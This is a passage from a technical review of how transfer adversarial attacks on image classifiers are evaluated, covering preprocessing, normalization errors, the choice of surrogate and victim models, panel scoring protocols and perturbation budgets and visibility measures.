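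The corresponding error rates are 13.84% without the official preprocessing and 12.21% with it, so preprocessing removed 1.63 points, or about 12% of the apparent successes. On 5,000 images, that is about 80 per victim. This may overstate the effect on the attack. Li and colleagues chose images that every victim classified correctly, presumably with the official preprocessing. Without it, the victims may misclassify some of the clean images, and a clean error rate of 1.6% would account for the entire difference. Testing the clean images both ways would show how much of the difference the attack caused.

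I-FGSM is also a weak attack, so preprocessing has few successes to remove. Li and colleagues mention "similar observations" for other attacks and surrogates but give no figures. With preprocessing, their best combination of input augmentations, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, reduces average accuracy to 35.7%, a success rate of 64.3%. Without preprocessing, the success rate would have been about 73% if preprocessing again removed 12% of successes, or about 66% if it again removed 1.6 points. Either is possible. A strong attack has more successes that preprocessing could remove, but this combination includes DI, which computes its gradients on resized copies, so its perturbations may survive resizing better.

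The geometry shows what the victim loses. A common pipeline enlarges a 224-pixel image to 256 × 256 and cuts out the central 224 × 224. The share of the area that remains is

$$\left(\frac{224}{256}\right)^2 = \frac{49}{64} \approx 76.6\%.$$

The crop discards a border 14 pixels wide in the original image, along with any perturbation there. Bilinear interpolation slightly blurs the rest, because it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. For this enlargement, one-pixel stripes alternating between +ε and −ε keep half their amplitude on average, and a one-pixel checkerboard keeps a quarter. A patch of uniform sign many pixels wide stays almost unchanged. Attacks that produce smoother perturbations should therefore lose less, so preprocessing could lower the success rates of two attacks and also change which one ranks higher.

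When the attacker doesn't know the victim's preprocessing pipeline, Li and colleagues suggest resizing images to the surrogate's default input size without cropping. If the surrogate crops, the border pixels don't affect its loss and receive no gradient. A victim that uses the whole image would then get an input with an unperturbed border.

### Images of 299 pixels and models of 224

Wang and colleagues use a public set of 1,000 images at 299 × 299 pixels, the standard input size for Inception v3. They resize every image to 224 × 224, the size most of the other models in their tests expect, which leaves 56% of the original number of pixels.

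Whether the evaluator resizes images before or after the attack can change the attack's score, even with the same models and ε. If the evaluator shrinks the image to 224 pixels first, the perturbation reaches a 224-pixel victim without any blurring. If the attack runs at 299 pixels, shrinking the image afterwards averages about 1.8 pixels into each new one and removes some of the perturbation's fine detail, so the attack can score lower on the same victim.

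Inception v3 normally takes 299-pixel inputs, which are larger than the 224-pixel adversarial images. Using the 224-pixel images directly may cause extra errors on clean images, because the model wasn't trained at that scale. Enlarging them to 299 pixels may weaken the attack, because interpolation blurs the perturbation. In Wang and colleagues' results, I-FGSM images from ResNet-50 fool Inception v3 about half as often as they fool MobileNet-v2 or VGG-16. Its architecture may well be harder to transfer to, but the difference in input size could account for part of the gap.

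The budget also applies only at the image size where the evaluator enforces it. An adversarial image that stays within 16 grey levels of a 224-pixel original may, after it is enlarged to 299 pixels, differ from the 299-pixel original by far more than 16 levels near sharp edges. This happens because shrinking and enlarging a photograph loses detail even without an attack.

### Normalization and other coding errors

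Models differ in how their inputs must be scaled. Many ResNet implementations scale colour values to between 0 and 1, subtract a mean for each channel, and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Inception models usually take values from −1 to 1. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used the VGG and Inception preprocessing functions but took its measurements after mapping the images back to the 0–255 range. It also notes that some papers don't mention rounding.

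Mistakes with these scales can move a transfer rate in either direction. The common ones are:

- **Wrong normalization on the victim.** The wrong mean, the wrong channel order or normalizing twice makes the victim misclassify clean images. If the evaluator counts every error as a success, the attack looks stronger than it is.
- **A budget in the wrong units.** If the code applies ε = 16/255 to normalized values, the real limit is about 3.6 grey levels for a typical ResNet and 8 for a model that takes values from −1 to 1. The attack then looks weaker than it is.
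- **Clipping in the wrong units.** Values from a ResNet's normalizer run from about −2.1 to 2.6. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 destroys everything darker than the channel mean, which alters the picture far more than the attack does.
- **Clipping before resizing.** A later resize can break the limits that the code has just enforced. Bilinear interpolation can't make the largest change any larger, but bicubic interpolation uses some negative weights and can. The evaluator should clip last, at the size of the file that will go to the victim.
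- **Truncating by accident.** Converting an array directly to 8-bit integers usually drops the fraction instead of rounding. A value that should be 116 may sit in memory as 115.99999 and end up as 115. At the lower edge of the budget, this puts the pixel one level outside it.

A perturbation budget is also ambiguous if its pixel scale isn't stated. Zhu and colleagues give the maximum perturbation in most of their white-box tests as 0.3, which is 76.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 17 on a typical ResNet's normalized scale.

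Two checks catch most of these errors. The evaluator can run the clean images through the same code and compare each victim model's accuracy with its published figure. They can also reload the saved files and subtract the originals at the same size. For I-FGSM at ε = 16/255, the largest difference in an image should be 16. If it is 3 or 4, the code has probably applied ε to normalized values.

### Testing the network or the whole pipeline

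One argument for leaving out the preprocessing is that models come with different resize and crop settings, and a victim that crops heavily may look robust only because it discards the edges of the perturbation. Giving every network the same pixels removes that difference, which helps a researcher who wants to know whether two architectures share the same weaknesses.

Developers tune and evaluate a network together with its preprocessing, and objects appear at a different scale without it. A higher error rate in a test that skips preprocessing may therefore reflect unfamiliar input as well as transfer. The result also doesn't describe a threat to anyone who uses the model, because an attacker can't feed a floating-point array into a deployed network. To estimate a threat, the evaluator should save the images and run them through the victim's full pipeline. This is harder with commercial services,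 because outsiders don't know what the pipeline is.

The full pipeline also seems the better default for ranking attacks, because it takes almost no extra compute and doesn't reward fine patterns that a resize would remove. The network-only test is worth running as well when the two might rank attacks differently, for instance when one attack produces much smoother perturbations than another.

A report of a network-only test should give the image size at which the attack ran, the size each victim received, the normalization for each model, whether pixel values were rounded, and each victim's accuracy on the clean images under the same conditions. For a pipeline test, it should also give the file format and JPEG quality, the rounding method, the resize and crop sizes, and the interpolation method and the library used, since libraries shrink images differently. Clean accuracy should then be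 measured on files saved and loaded in the same way. Publishing the saved adversarial files lets others repeat the test with a different pipeline without rerunning the attack.

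## Choosing surrogate and victim models

A transfer rate measured with a single surrogate and victim depends heavily on which two models the evaluator chooses. Yu and colleagues ran the DI attack at ε = 16/255 on the same set of clean images with different surrogates. Images made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, 76.3% of the time and DeiT-B, a vision transformer, 7.1% of the time. When the surrogate was ViT-B/16, another transformer, the rates were 38.8% for VGG-16 and 63.8% for DeiT-B.

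### Twelve attacks on eighteen victims

Yu and colleagues ran twelve attacks from seven surrogates and tested them on eighteen models of four kinds:

- four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception v3);
- seven vision transformers (three sizes of ViT, three of DeiT, and one Swin);
- four spiking networks;
- three dynamic networks, which look at a shrunken copy of the image first and then at selected patches until they are confident.

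The surrogates were the four convolutional networks and one transformer from each of the ViT, DeiT and Swin families. The group used 5,000 images and ran PGD for 40 steps of size 2/255. They ran six of the twelve attacks on every surrogate and the rest on only some.

Two of those others, LinBP and SGM, change how gradients travel back through ResNet-50. LinBP skips the nonlinear layers on the backward pass, and SGM gives more weight to gradients that arrive through skip connections. The table gives their success rates from ResNet-50. The averages are recomputed from the published rates and leave out ResNet-50 as a victim.

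| Victims | LinBP | SGM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.5% | 85.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Three convolutional networks | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Seven transformers | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Four spiking networks | 82.9% | 68.7% |
| Three dynamic networks | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| All seventeen | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| Thirteen, without the spiking networks | 30.0% | 30.6% |

LinBP beats SGM on every convolutional and spiking victim but loses to it on every transformer. LinBP leads by 2.9 points over all seventeen victims, but SGM is slightly ahead without the four spiking networks. Those four are two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, each converted in two ways, so including them all gives convolutional networks extra weight. On a panel of only convolutional networks, as in most earlier papers, LinBP would look better by nine points.

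Which of two attacks transfers better can depend on both the victim and the surrogate. IR, which discourages interactions between parts of the perturbation, beats MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and transformers but loses to it on spiking and dynamic networks. TI does better than PGD on six of the seven transformers when the surrogate is ResNet-50, but worse on all six of the other transformers when the surrogate is ViT-B/16.

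Some reversals in attack rankings may have little to do with architecture. TI does worse than PGD on VGG-16 (31.2% to 40.9%) but better on the dynamic network with the smallest patches (23.7% to 7.7%). Yu and colleagues reported the dynamic networks' results at a confidence threshold of 0, where most attacks do worst. At that setting, the network presumably stops after its first pass, which uses a shrunken image. TI smooths its perturbation, and smooth perturbations survive shrinking better, so image size may explain the reversal.

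The group's own figures contradict its further conclusion that two attacks designed for transformers improve transfer to all models. One of them, SE, uses predictions from every transformer block instead of only the last. Adding it to PGD on ViT-B/16 raises the success rate on ViT-S/16 from 57.6% to 72.3%, but lowers it on ViT-L/16 from 36.4% to 32.0% and on Swin-B from 14.0% to 9.6%.

### Three scores for a whole panel

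Yu and colleagues propose three protocols that each reduce the panel to one number. In the first, the evaluator averages the outputs of all eighteen models and counts how often the combined prediction is wrong. The second is the average number of models that an image fools. The third is the share of images that fool all eighteen. If $F_i$ is the number of models that image $i$ fools and $N$ is the number of images, the second and third are

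$$P_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i, \qquad P_3 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}(F_i = 18).$$

| Surrogate and attack | Averaged ensemble fooled | Models fooled, of 18 | All 18 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50, SGM | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| DenseNet-121, DI | 20.10% | 7.82 | 0.82% |
| ViT-B/16, DI | 36.62% | 9.40 | 5.56% |
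| DeiT-B/16, DI | 27.74% | 9.49 | 5.28% |

The highest scores on the three protocols are 36.62%, 9.49 models and 5.56%, all for DI on a transformer. The group scored only ten of the twelve attacks this way, leaving out SE and its companion PNA. Both raise DI's success rate on most victims, so the maximum for the full set of attacks could be higher.

$P_2$ is eighteen times the mean success rate, and it evidently includes the surrogate. LinBP's published rates on the individual models add up to 8.21 with the surrogate, ResNet-50, and 7.21 without it, and its published score is 8.29. The surrogate therefore adds one fooled model to the count for nearly every image.

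The first protocol is harder to pass than it sounds, because fooled models often predict different wrong labels. Suppose eight models give the true label a probability of 0.9, and the other ten are split evenly among five wrong labels, each model giving its label 0.9. The true label then averages at least 8 × 0.9/18 = 0.4, while no wrong label gets much more than 0.1, so the ensemble predicts the true label even though most of its members are fooled. The paper also describes the averaging as over logits in one place and over probabilities in another. These can give different answers, since a model with unusually large logits has more influence when logits are averaged.

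One printed result, for VMI (momentum with variance tuning) on Inception v3, is impossible. The three scores are printed as 3.38, 0.06 and 1.40, which would mean that 1.40% of images fooled all eighteen models but the average image fooled only 0.06 models. That 1.40% alone would bring the average to 0.25. The numbers are probably in the wrong order and should read 1.40%, 3.38 models and 0.06%.

### Should one image have to fool every model?

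Most attackers want to fool one system, so they don't need an image that fools every model. What matters to the system's owner is the attack's success rate on that system with the best available surrogate. If the attacker doesn't know which model the system runs, the expected success rate is the average of the rates on the models it might run, weighted by how likely each one is.

The third protocol does describe an attacker who must get one file past many systems at once, such as an image meant to evade the filters of several platforms. Even then, the panel should contain the models those platforms use, and it seems unlikely that many platforms use spiking networks.

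Adding a victim also either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, so scores from panels of different sizes aren't comparable. The score depends heavily on the test images too. With SGM, 61 of the 5,000 images fooled all eighteen models, whereas only about one in a billion would if its successes on the different victims were independent. The successes are evidently concentrated on the same easily fooled images, and a test set with more of them would give a higher score.

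Yu and colleagues take the low scores to confirm that earlier work overestimated transferability. The scores under the third protocol are weak evidence of this, because almost any attack scores low when it must fool every model. The success rates on individual victims are better evidence, since attacks built on convolutional surrogates transfer poorly to transformers. But an attacker can choose a different surrogate. DI's rate on DeiT-B rises ninefold when ViT-B/16 replaces ResNet-50, so a test with only convolutional surrogates would badly underestimate the threat to that model.

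### Averaging over surrogates

In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues use ten models as surrogates in turn and test each on the other nine. For surrogate $s$ and the set $M$ of all ten models, the average accuracy is

$$\mathrm{AA}(s) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{v \in M,\, v \neq s} \mathrm{acc}_v(s),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_v(s)$ is victim $v$'s accuracy on images made on $s$. They then report three summaries:

- AAA, the mean of AA over the surrogates;
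- BAA, the lowest AA, which is the best case for the attacker;
- WAA, the highest AA, which is the attacker's worst case.

With Li and colleagues' best combination of input augmentations, at ε = 8/255, victim accuracy averages 42.4% across surrogates (AAA). It ranges from 32.7% with ViT-B, the best surrogate (BAA), to 58.6% with Inception v3, the worst (WAA), so the attack fools the victims about 67% of the time with the best surrogate and 41% with the worst. Adding LinBP to this combination makes the range much wider, from 18.8% with ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, to 90.1% with EfficientNetV2-M.

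AAA is a reasonable basis for ranking methods, because a method that works on only one surrogate can't score well. BAA is more relevant for estimating a threat. An attacker can test surrogates against other models on their own machine and discard the bad ones, so the worst case is mostly a measure of how general the method is.

BAA is slightly too favourable to the attacker if the evaluator picks the best surrogate after seeing the results on the victims, because a real attacker has to choose beforehand. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the surrogate on one set of victims and reporting its rate on another.

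All three summaries are also comparable across attacks only if every attack uses the same surrogates. PNA, which skips gradients through a transformer's attention layers, runs on only four of the ten surrogates. Augmentations combined with PNA have a WAA of 31.5% over those four. The same augmentations without PNA have a WAA of 45.2% over those four and 58.6% over all ten. Using the ten-surrogate figure would roughly double PNA's advantage, from 13.7 to 27.1 percentage points.

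Li and colleagues leave the surrogate out of its own average, but Wang and colleagues include it. If an average covers $n$ models, the surrogate's own rate is $w$ and the mean over the rest is $m$, the printed figure is

$$m + \frac{w-m}{n}.$$

This explains the gap between I-FGSM's two averages given earlier, 21.7% and 27.7%. Including the surrogate in the average can also reverse a ranking. With the surrogate included, plain FGSM averages 30.3% in their table. I-FGS²M, which scales each pixel's step by the size of its gradient, averages 31.4%, and VA-I-FGSM, which takes larger steps and lets the perturbation exceed the budget during intermediate steps, averages 32.3%. Without the surrogate, the two newer attacks fall to 25.7% and 26.7%, below FGSM's 28.7%.

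### Different weights under the same name

An architecture's name doesn't identify a specific model, so two papers can both report results on ResNet-50 but for different victims. The software library torchvision, for example, has two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, with clean accuracies of about 76.1% and 80.9%. The newer set comes from a longer training run with softened labels and blended training images, either of which could plausibly make the model harder to fool with transferred images. The old setting `pretrained=True` loads the older weights, while selecting the default weights loads the newer ones.

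The official preprocessing also differs. Both versions crop to 224 pixels, but the older one first resizes the image's shorter side to 256 pixels and the newer one to 232. On a square image, the newer crop keeps about 93% of the area and the older one about 77%, so the newer version cuts off less of the perturbation.

Li and colleagues provide evidence that training matters, using ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, which share an architecture but were trained differently. Adversarial images made with SGM on ResNet-50 reduce accuracy to 48.3% on ViT-B, 47.6% on DeiT-B and 36.8% on BEiT-B. The models differ even more as surrogates. Adding SE to the combined augmentations strengthens the attack from DeiT-B, cutting average victim accuracy from 36.6% to 18.6%, but weakens the attack from ViT-B, raising average victim accuracy from 32.7% to 35.9%. Testing SE on only one of these models could therefore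 show either a large gain or a small loss.

### Models used for tuning and for testing

Many attacks have settings, such as which middle layer to attack. If a researcher tunes them on the same victim models used to report results, the reported success rate partly reflects that tuning. Testing on new images doesn't remove the problem, because the settings may still suit those particular models.

Li and colleagues tuned on 500 separate images, but with the same ten models that supply their main results. They then tested on 15 more victims that had played no part in the tuning, seven convolutional networks and eight transformers. Average victim accuracy was higher on the new models, and two of the leading attacks changed places:

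| Attack, with combined augmentations | Nine original victims | Fifteen held-out victims |
|---|---|---|
| SE on DeiT-B | 18.6% | 36.4% |
| LinBP on ConvNeXt-B | 18.8% | 30.8% |
| No addition, on DeiT-B | 36.6% | 48.9% |
| No addition, on ConvNeXt-B | 33.6% | 42.5% |

SE's lead of 0.2 points became a deficit of 5.6 on the new victims. Most of the change probably comes from the different mix of victims rather than from tuning. Li and colleagues tuned LinBP and left SE at the settings from its original paper, yet SE lost more. The new victims also resisted the augmentations alone, which ran at default settings, although the group had picked that combination on the original ten models. Measuring overfitting from tuning would require comparing tuned and default versions of the same attack on both sets of victims.

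Some of these victims also come from the same families as the models used in tuning, including larger versions of ViT, DeiT and BEiT, and successors to ConvNeXt and Swin. To test whether an attack works on a new kind of model, a researcher has to keep an entire family out of the tuning.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

Attackers can also use an adversarially trained model as the surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. They made the adversarial images with MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients over copies of the image ranging from black to full brightness. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the test set had 2,000 images, two per class.

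The group reports victim accuracy on all images, including those the victims misclassified before the attack. Adversarially trained models misclassify more clean images, so the table also lists average clean accuracy and the net share of correct predictions lost to the attack, both computed from the published results.

| Surrogates | Victims | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct predictions lost |
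|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The choice of surrogate changes the threat estimate by a factor of three when the victim is adversarially trained. A developer who tested such a model only with standard surrogates would conclude that it resists most transferred images, but this conclusion would not hold for an attacker who downloads another adversarially trained model and uses it as the surrogate.

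However, those victims had only mild protection. They were trained with a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the attack budget, and a white-box PGD attack at 5/255 cuts their accuracy to between 6% and 13%. Li and colleagues tested three more robust victims at 8/255. With their combined augmentations, the victims' accuracy was 94.2% when the surrogate was a standard ResNet-50 and 86.4% when it was an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained surrogate more than doubled the error rate, from 5.8% to 13.6%, but most of the adversarial images still failed to fool the victims.

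Adversarially trained surrogates have a smaller and less reliable advantage against standard victims. They do better than standard surrogates in 27 of the 32 pairings that Awad and colleagues tested. Three of the five exceptions involve closely related architectures. For example, DenseNet-201 has 8.5% accuracy on adversarial images from a standard DenseNet-121 and 12.0% on those from the adversarially trained version. Architecture matters at least as much as the type of training. Averaged over the eight standard victims, a standard EfficientNet-B0 is a better surrogate than the adversarially trained versions of the other three architectures.

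Whether an adversarially trained surrogate helps may also depend on the attack. In TA-Bench, switching from a standard to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 strengthens plain I-FGSM, lowering average victim accuracy from 87.8% to 47.5%, but weakens the attack with combined augmentations, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 43.0%. Strong augmentation may already provide most of the benefit of a robust surrogate against standard models. Awad and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained surrogates with only one attack, so their results can't show whether the benefit depends on the attack.

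They explain their findings by the features that the models use. In the example images they inspected, adversarially trained networks relied more on an object's shape and less on fine texture, and different models are more likely to share shape features. They conclude that wide use of adversarial training could make classifiers collectively easier to attack. But the danger comes from public weights. A company that trains a robust classifier and keeps its weights private doesn't give attackers a new surrogate, and attackers can already download robust models or train their own.

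### How to compose a panel

1. **Decide what the rate is for.** To estimate the threat to a particular system, list the models it might run. To rank attacks, choose victims from several families, including recent ones.
2. **Group related models.** Put different sizes, conversions and variants of one network in the same group. Average within each group first and then across groups, so that four versions of a network don't get four votes.
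3. **Fix the weights.** Record the library version, the name of the weights, a checksum of the file, the preprocessing and the clean accuracy on the test images.
4. **Vary the surrogates.** Include an older convolutional network, a recent one, a transformer and an adversarially trained model. If an attack can't run on all of them, compare it with a baseline on the ones where it can.
5. **Separate tuning from testing.** Use one set of victims to choose settings and the best surrogate, and another for the results. Keep at least one whole family for the second set, and don't go back to change settings after seeing its results.
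6. **Publish the full grid.** Give the rate for every surrogate and victim, with each surrogate's rate on itself marked and left out of the averages. Report the mean, the best surrogate and the hardest victim.
7. **Check the ranking.** Recompute it with each group of victims left out in turn. If two attacks change places, as LinBP and SGM do without the spiking networks, report which attack wins on which group and don't name an overall winner.

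## Setting the perturbation budget and measuring visibility

Two attacks with the same $L_\infty$ budget can change an image by very different amounts, because the budget limits only the largest change to any single colour value. At ε = 16/255, an attack can change one value by 16 levels or all of them by 16 and stay within the limit. Few people would notice the first change, but the second can show up as grain in a clear sky.

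The $L_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, takes account of all of them. In an image with $N$ colour values, a perturbation δ within the budget satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has $N$ = 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{N}$ is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest possible $L_2$ norm of the perturbation is about 6.1 at ε = 4/255, 12.2 at 8/255 and 24.3 at 16/255. An attack reaches this maximum only if it changes every value by the full ε.

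Li and colleagues' TA-Bench also has an $L_2$ budget of 5. Spread evenly over the image, that is 3.3 grey levels per value, less than ε = 4/255 allows. But an attack with only this $L_2$ limit could also move 25 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged, so success rates under the two kinds of budget aren't comparable. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) reports that $L_\infty$ attacks transfer better than $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks, but also that many of their images look less like the originals. Part of the $L_\infty$ attacks' advantage may come from larger perturbations.

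The $L_2$ norm also grows with image size. At 299 × 299 pixels, ε = 16/255 allows a norm of up to 32.5. Dividing the norm by $\sqrt{N}$ gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is comparable across image sizes and easy to interpret in grey levels.

### How much of the budget an attack uses

FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full ε, so its RMS change at ε = 16/255 is close to 16 grey levels. In *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) found that PGD has an RMS change of only about 7 at the same budget, less than FGSM has at half the budget. Adding momentum raises PGD's RMS change to about 12 because the steps are steadier and cancel each other less.

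Iterative attacks use less of the budget because later steps partly undo earlier ones. Ten steps of 1.6 grey levels move a pixel value by 16 if the gradient keeps the same sign, but the RMS change is 5.1 if the signs are random.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that FGSM transferred better than PGD to commercial vision services, a result that has puzzled several groups. The paper suggested that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information a surrogate provides. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM also makes larger changes under the same $L_\infty$ limit, which offers a simple explanation for the result.

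Chen and colleagues tested how perturbation size affects transfer by running seven update rules on four surrogates at ε = 16/255, stopping each attack when the surrogate's loss reached the same value. With one exception, the rules that produced larger RMS changes transferred better to nine victims. Adding a loss term that rewarded larger changes raised the transfer rate for every rule. When the researchers instead stopped the attacks at an RMS change of 15, almost all the rules transferred about equally well.

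The seven rules differ only in how they turn gradients into steps. None uses input augmentation or alters the surrogate, so the experiment doesn't show that all attacks perform equally well when their perturbations are the same size. An RMS change of 15 under a limit of 16 also means that most values change by close to the limit, which leaves the rules little room to differ.

Yu and colleagues compared attacks with more varied mechanisms and found little correlation between transfer and the $L_2$ norm. But they also describe the norms of different attacks on the same surrogate as similar, so the norm couldn't explain much of the difference in transfer between those attacks. The two results are compatible if transfer depends on both perturbation size and other features of the attack.

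### Five measures of visibility

Zhao and colleagues compared PGD with 23 transfer attacks, using five measures of how far the adversarial images differ from the originals:

- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the RMS change on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. Higher values mean smaller changes. A perturbation that uses all of ε = 16/255 has a PSNR of about 24.05.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.
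- **ΔE** is the difference in colour between corresponding pixels, averaged over the image. The formula, CIEDE2000, approximates how people perceive colour differences.
- **LPIPS** runs both images through a neural network, here AlexNet, and measures how much its internal activations differ.
- **FID** compares whole sets of images. It fits one Gaussian distribution to Inception v3's features for the originals and another to those for the adversarial images, then measures the distance between the two.

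The table gives results for seven of the attacks at ε = 16/255. FIA disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's prediction, this version of RFA uses a surrogate adversarially trained at $L_\infty$ = 8/255, and GAPF and CDA are generators.

| Attack | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | ΔE (lower is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
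| PGD | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DI | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| FIA | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 139.5 |
| RFA | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| GAPF | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 0.250 | 215.2 |
| CDA | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, concluded that all transfer attacks are more visible than PGD. The later version changed this to "almost all". The only exceptions at this budget are two variants of RFA, which have higher SSIM than PGD but are worse on the other four measures.

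DI's PSNR is 0.1 decibels below PGD's and its LPIPS is 0.001 higher, differences that nobody is likely to notice. But DI fools DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images and PGD on 79.6%, a gain that larger perturbations can't explain. MI-FGSM changes images much more than DI does and succeeds less often, at 85.7%, so more visible perturbations don't always transfer better.

The measures can also give conflicting results for the same attack. RFA has the second-lowest PSNR of all 24 attacks, which would make it one of the most visible, but it also has the highest SSIM, which would make it the least visible. Zhao and colleagues explain that its perturbations are mostly smooth and leave the image's structure fairly intact.

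FID is a questionable measure of visibility because it uses the features of an image classifier, Inception v3. An attack that transfers well to Inception v3 is likely to disturb those features whether or not a person can see the change. DI's FID is almost twice PGD's, even though the other four measures are nearly equal. FID and transfer may therefore be correlated partly because both measure how much an attack disturbs a classifier's features. LPIPS also uses a classifier's features, but DI barely raises it.

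### What people and classifiers can tell apart

Zhao and colleagues also ran a user study with ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples. For each of ten original photographs, they compared every pair of the 24 attacks, including each attack with itself, which gave 300 pairs per photograph and 3,000 in total. The students said which image in each pair had the higher visual quality, or that the two were similar. They judged the generators' images to be the worst, and images from attacks in the same family looked more alike than images from different families.

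The study supports the broad ranking, but participants compared each pair of attacks on only ten photographs, too few to rank attacks that are similarly visible. The participants also knew what adversarial perturbations look like, which may have made them better than most people at spotting them. And they compared two altered images instead of an altered image with its original. Their answers therefore show which attacks look worse, but not at what budget an ordinary viewer would suspect that an image had been altered.

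A defender may also use software to look for perturbations. The group trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, using 400 images per attack for training and 100 for testing. It identified the right attack 60.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for random guessing, and the right family 75.6% of the time. The generators were the easiest to identify. Victim models classified almost all of CDA's images as "harp", which would reveal the attack to anyone who monitored predictions. But the ResNet-18 was trained on examples of every attack and wasn't tested on separating adversarial images from clean ones, so these figures don't measure how well a detector would work against an unfamiliar attack.

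### Rankings at different budgets

Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changes with ε, so a comparison at one budget doesn't establish which attack is better in general. A larger budget usually improves transfer, but their IR images transferred better to convolutional networks at ε = 16/255 than at 32/255.

Zhao and colleagues report much weaker results for CDA at ε = 8/255 than at 16/255, although they say their findings about transfer hold at both. At 16/255, CDA fools DenseNet-121 on 99.2% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD. At 8/255, CDA's success rate falls to 45.4%, below PGD's 53.9%. DI's rate falls only from 99.0% to 91.6%.

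CDA's score may also depend on the perturbation limit used in training. CDA trains its generators with a limit of 10/255, and the evaluator then clips their output to the test limit. With GAP, an older generator, changing the training limit from 4/255 to 32/255 changed the success rate at a test limit of 16/255 by about 25 points. A moderate training limit, between 8/255 and 16/255, worked best at every test limit. Anyone reporting a generator's results should therefore give both limits.

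Large budgets can also hide differences between attacks, because many success rates come close to 100%. On DenseNet-121, nine of the 23 attacks score between 97.1% and 99.6% at ε = 16/255, but the same nine range from 45.4% to 93.5% at 8/255. On victims that are harder to fool, success rates at a small budget can be too low to separate the attacks. At 8/255, most attacks fool ViT-B/16 on fewer than 25% of images, including the 5.3% it misclassifies without any attack. An evaluator needs budgets at which success rates are close to neither 100% nor the victim's clean error.

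### Transfer or general damage to the image

Wang, Zheng and colleagues raise a different objection to ε = 16/255 in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026). They argue that a perturbation this large may damage the image enough to cause errors in many models, even if the models share no particular weakness. An evaluator would count those errors as transfer. They therefore use untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255 as their main test.

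The test set contained 500 images that all the models classified correctly. At ε = 16/255, PGD images from an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four standard classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. At ε = 4/255, the best of seven attacks run on a standard ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 14.3%.

The 78.5% and 14.3% come from different attacks and different surrogates, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the budget. On the same three victims, OPS from a ResNet-50 falls from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. PGD from that ResNet-50 falls from 6.2% to 2.8%. The comparison doesn't include PGD from the adversarially trained Swin-B at 4/255, so we can't tell how far its 78.5% would fall.

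The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% is consistent with both explanations, because we would also expect success to fall at a smaller budget if OPS had found a weakness that the models share. In a roughly linear model, a quarter of the perturbation moves an image about a quarter as far towards the decision boundary, so fewer images cross it.

PGD's 6.2% is evidence that a budget of 16/255 doesn't do widespread damage by itself. Its images have the same $L_\infty$ limit as those from OPS, and three modern classifiers still get nearly 94% of them right. However, the perturbations from OPS and from the adversarially trained Swin-B may be larger or smoother. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, RFA's PSNR of 24.5 corresponds to an RMS change of about 15 grey levels, against about 10 for PGD. An increase in size like this might explain some of the difference between surrogates, but it seems unlikely to raise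 6.2% to 78.5% unless the direction of the perturbation also matters.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report targeted attacks, which give clearer evidence of transfer. At 16/255, OPS produces the chosen label on 11.7% of images on average. General damage to an image would rarely lead a model to one particular label out of 1,000, so at least some of the success at this budget is transfer. The other six attacks score at most 1.6%, but targeted attacks are much harder, so these low scores don't show that the six attacks' untargeted successes came from damage.

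### Noise and other controls

Their comparison of attacks on standard classifiers has no row for random noise, which would test the objection more directly. Ozbulak and colleagues' earlier test with noise doesn't settle it either, because they allowed changes of up to 38/255 and repeated tries. An evaluator can apply several controls to the same images at the same budget:

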